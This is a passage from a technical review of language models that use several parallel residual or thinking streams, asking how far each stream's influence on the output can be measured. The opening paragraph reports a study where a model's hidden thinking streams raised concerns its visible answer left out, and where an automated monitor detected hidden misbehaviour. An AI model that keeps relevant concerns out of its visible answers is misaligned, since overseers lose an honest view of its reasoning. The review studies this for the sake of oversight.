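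Su and colleagues also argue that extra thinking streams make a model easier to monitor. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model with one input stream, one answer stream and eight thinking streams, then gave it everyday scenarios in which it had reason to raise a concern. In 44% of them, the thinking streams contained a relevant concern that the visible answer left out, compared with 6% for the model's ordinary reasoning before this training. An automated monitor identifying hidden misbehaviour from the reasoning was right 44% of the time instead of 26%, although the confidence intervals overlap. The paper reports improvements on all four of its measures, but the larger model's score on one of them went from 0.78 to 0.74.

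These results show that the thinking streams contain information an observer can use, but not that the information affected the answer. If anything, the 44% figure covers cases where a thought left no visible trace in the answer. The model may also have learned to write such remarks from its training data, 3,864 conversations that other models wrote in the ten-stream format.

A more direct measurement would hold the text fixed, block the answer stream's attention to one thinking stream, and compare the predictions for each word. The thinking stream also feeds the other streams, so the analyst would have to decide whether to block those routes too.

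### Separate objectives for separate streams

Hyper-connection streams produce no text of their own, but a developer can still give them roles by training them for separate objectives. Agarwal and colleagues did this in the document-search models described earlier, using a lexical and a semantic objective. For the lexical objective, the model gives every word in a text a weight and scores a document by the words it shares with the query. For the semantic objective, the model turns each text into a single vector and compares the vectors. In the four-stream model, the lexical output reads only streams 0 and 1 at the last layer, and the semantic output reads only streams 2 and 3. In the control model, both outputs read the average of all four streams.

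The assignment applies only at the top of the network. Every sublayer below can read from and write to all four streams, so nothing forces the streams to keep separate roles there.

The streams diverge only in the last layers, where they form two groups. Streams with the same objective have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, compared with about 0.26 for streams with different objectives. The residual mixers also exchange less between streams. In the last feed-forward sublayers, an average of about 0.8 of each stream stays in place, compared with 0.48 in the control model.

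Agarwal and colleagues also measured how strongly each objective's training signal reaches each stream. In the lower layers, about half of each objective's signal reaches its assigned streams, as it would if the signal were spread evenly. Near the top, the signal concentrates on the assigned streams, earlier and more sharply for the lexical objective than for the semantic one. Part of this pattern follows from the design, because each output is computed only from its assigned streams at the last layer, so all of its objective's signal must reach those streams there.

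The two groups of streams may hold much the same information in different coordinates, because CKA, the similarity score that ignores rotation and constant offsets, stayed close to 1 throughout the network. Adding a fixed vector to the semantic streams, for example, could sharply lower the cosine similarity between the groups while leaving CKA at 1.

The read and write maps show most directly that the roles are not independent. Both start near an even split between the two groups. By the end of training, the last feed-forward sublayer takes about 80% of its read weight from the lexical streams and puts about 75% of its write weight on the semantic ones. The last attention sublayer still reads evenly but writes almost entirely to the semantic streams. So much of what the semantic streams hold at the top comes from sublayers that read lexical streams. (These are shares of weight and leave out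 the lengths of the streams.)

The mixers contribute little to this. When Agarwal and colleagues fixed them all to the identity and trained again, separate objectives still raised a search-quality score that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.0131, compared with 0.0119 with learned mixers.

With four streams, the separate objectives improved the average score from 0.4410 to 0.4529 and raised scores on 9 of the 13 document collections. The four exceptions are the collections where a purely lexical model beats a purely semantic one. This suggests that the objectives mainly helped semantic search. That would fit the direction in which the last sublayers pass content, but the paper doesn't test that link.

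A label such as "semantic stream" reliably describes what the final vector is for, but not where its content came from. An analyst could measure how much the semantic stream depends on the lexical streams by zeroing them a few layers before the top and checking how much semantic search deteriorates. These models only encode text, so it is also unclear whether a text generator would behave the same way.

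### A fact that only one stream can see

A stronger test of influence is to put a fact in one stream and question another stream about it. If the second stream answers correctly more often than chance, the fact must have reached it from the first. This test requires no assumption about what weights mean.

ParScale can't take this test, because all its streams receive the same text and meet only at the final merge. Raaschou-jensen and colleagues designed BatchParScale to let streams with different texts exchange information earlier. Each stream attends to its own past as usual. At a few communication positions, it can also attend to the communication positions of the other streams. If $C_p$ is the set of such positions in stream $p$, position $t$ in stream $p$ can read position $s$ in another stream $r$ only when

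$$t \in C_p, \qquad s \in C_r, \qquad s \le t.$$

A fact has to reach a communication position in its own stream, cross to one in the other stream, and then travel forward through that stream's ordinary attention. These positions are evenly spaced in the static version, while a router chooses them separately at each layer in the dynamic version.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained small, four-layer models to retrieve a fact hidden in one of four or eight streams. Most of the models learned to answer in the stream that held the fact, and the larger ones often answered correctly in the other streams too. So the channel between streams can carry a specific fact when the training task requires it.

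Ordinary language-model training didn't have this effect. The researchers added the mechanism to the existing model Qwen3-0.6B and continued training it on 100 million tokens of web text. With four streams, the loss on new text was 2.853, compared with 2.912 for ParScale and 3.121 for ordinary fine-tuning. They then tested whether facts crossed between streams. The last column of the table shows the original model's score with all the evidence in a single text.

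| Test | Chance | Exchange on | Exchange off | Evidence in one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access code, asked in streams without it | 10% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 100% |
| Synthetic question that combines two records | 25% | 26% | 35% | 100% |
| WikiHop, questions that combine several documents | about 5% | 23% | 6% | 36% |

On the first test, streams without the code do no better than guessing, although the original model solves the task perfectly when it can see the evidence. The second result is also close to chance, and the higher score with the exchange off may be noise, since there were only 100 questions.

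A model can get much of its WikiHop score from prior knowledge or clues in the list of possible answers, even with the exchange between streams off. Raaschou-jensen and colleagues fine-tuned one model on WikiHop with the exchange on and another with it off throughout. The first scored 30%, and the second scored 23% without access to the documents in the other streams. In the earlier model, switching the exchange off lowered the score from 23% to 6%. That drop shows that the model had come to depend on the exchange, but it doesn't establish that the exchange was delivering the relevant facts.

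To remove such clues, the researchers wrote synthetic questions with eight options, so guessing would score 12.5% on average. A model with all the evidence in one text scored 98.4%. With the evidence split across streams, the best version scored 16.4%, answering 21 of 128 questions correctly, compared with about 16 expected from guessing.

### Why a lower loss did not mean better transfer

The models trained from scratch on short stories show the same gap between loss and facts. Without any hidden words in the training text, the BatchParScale models reached losses of 1.008 to 1.014, slightly below the 1.023 of ParScale with four streams. (The single-stream baseline had a loss of 1.711. That would make the benefit of four ParScale streams nearly 20 times as large as Chen and colleagues measured, so the comparison with this baseline is hard to trust.)

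To test these models on facts, the researchers put a short record in one stream and a question about it in another, with five possible answers. The static models answered all eight questions correctly when the record and question were in one text. Across streams, their scores ranged from two to five out of eight. Guessing would produce five or more correct answers about 1% of the time, but testing eight model variants gave eight chances for a lucky result. The model with the lowest loss answered two questions correctly across streams and only three with everything in one text, so poor communication between streams doesn't fully explain its low score.

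The exchange did not contribute facts, but it helped the dynamic models recover hidden words. In some training runs, Raaschou-jensen and colleagues gave the streams copies of the same story and hid 30% of the words in each copy independently, so a word missing from one stream was often visible in another. By the end of training, the dynamic models recovered 12 to 16 percentage points more of the hidden words with the exchange on than with it off. The static models gained almost nothing from it on this test.

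For one dynamic model, the researchers varied what the other streams contained. When all four streams held the same story, the exchange lowered the loss on hidden words from 3.33 to 2.52. When two of the four held random tokens instead, it lowered the loss from 3.32 to 2.51, so one other copy of the story was evidently enough for the same benefit. The model gave less attention to streams with different content, about 13% per stream whether they held a different story or random tokens.

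The model also seems to look up information in other streams by position. In the eight-stream models, a few attention heads put 85 to 94% of their cross-stream attention on the same position in another stream. Lookup by position works well when the streams are aligned copies, but it wouldn't locate an access code in an unrelated document.

An analyst who relied on attention here could easily name the wrong source. Raaschou-jensen and colleagues traced the strongest attention routes into each hidden word. In the eight-stream model with 30% of words hidden, 7.2% of this attention came from the matching position in another stream when the word was also hidden there, and only 0.1% when it was visible. Much of the rest came from nearby words, so the model may have been using the surrounding context instead of copying the word. They point out that attention weights can't show which it did, and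 suggest shifting the copies by a few tokens or giving the streams contradictory copies to see which one the prediction follows. Contradictory copies would also be a good test for merge weights, since the right attribution would be known for each word.

Of the designs considered here, BatchParScale provides the most trustworthy check, because the experimenter knows which stream contains the fact and can turn off the exchange between streams. The check works only if the questions can't be answered without the other stream, and WikiHop's questions could be.

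### Streams that the model creates and deletes

In the designs so far, the developer chooses the number of streams. Liu, Murty and colleagues (2026), in *Thoughtbubbles*, let the model choose it for each token. Every token starts with one residual stream. Before layers 3, 7 and 11, the model gives each stream a keep score and a fork score between 0 and 1, and multiplies both by the stream's cumulative score from the previous round:

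$$\hat p_{\text{keep}} = p_{\text{cum}}\, p_{\text{keep}}, \qquad \hat p_{\text{fork}} = p_{\text{cum}}\, p_{\text{fork}}.$$

The model then keeps the highest-scoring streams and forks, up to a budget that is usually two or four times the number of tokens. It always keeps each token's original stream. A low cumulative score weakens both the attention a stream receives and the updates that layers make to it, so ordinary next-token training is enough to teach the model which streams to score highly.

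Suppose a stream with a cumulative score of 0.8 gets a keep score of 0.9 and a fork score of 0.5. The original continues with a score of 0.72, and its fork starts with 0.40. If both reach the output with these scores, their weights are 64% and 36%. In most of the models that Liu and colleagues trained, each stream produces its own probabilities, and the model averages them with these weights. If the original gives "Paris" 60% and the fork gives it 90%, the merged probability is 71%, and the fork supplies 45% of it. Here, as described earlier, a share of the credit can be read literally as a probability. The largest model, with 1.9 billion parameters, averages the streams' vectors instead to save computation, so this calculation doesn't apply to it.

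Even where that share is exact, it leaves out much of what forks do. A fork sits just before its original in the sequence, so the original can attend to the fork but not the reverse. On average, an original stream attends to its own forks more than ten times as strongly as to other tokens. Liu and colleagues also tested a small model that used only the original stream at the output. Its loss was 3.21, compared with 3.17 when the output averaged all the streams and 3.27 for an ordinary model that had seen twice as much text. More than half of the gain over the ordinary model therefore remained without any direct contribution from the forks to the output, presumably because they passed information to the originals through attention.

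A deleted fork makes the problem worse. The model may create a fork before layer 3 and delete it before layer 7, after other streams have read from it. The fork then has no weight at the output and doesn't appear in any count of the final streams, but the prediction may still depend on it.

The scores show where the model spends its extra computation. Liu and colleagues compared the number of forks in short stretches of web text with the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over possible next tokens. Forks became more common as entropy rose, then less common at the highest levels. The pattern was similar when the entropies came from a separately trained model without forks, so it isn't just a side effect of forking. The researchers suggest that extra computation helps when a few options are plausible, but not at places such as the edge of a clause, where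 many continuations are possible and more computation won't narrow them down.

Where a model forks may matter as much as how many streams it uses. In models with 772 million parameters, making five copies of every token lowered perplexity from 21.22 to 20.90. Thoughtbubbles lowered it to 20.19 with an average budget of two streams per token, although its score-weighted attention and updates may account for some of the difference.

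A token's fork count also depends partly on the other tokens in the passage, because all the streams compete for the same budget. When the model processes a whole passage at once, forking on a difficult word near the end can prevent a fork near the beginning. If the budget stays at its full size while the model generates a short text, each token can fork far more often than in training, and perplexity rises to 23.10, compared with 21.18 when the budget grows with the text.

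The design guarantees which token a fork belongs to, but the model doesn't assign the fork a role that would show what it contributed. To measure that contribution, an analyst could delete a single token's forks as soon as they appear, without giving their places to other tokens, and see how the prediction changes.
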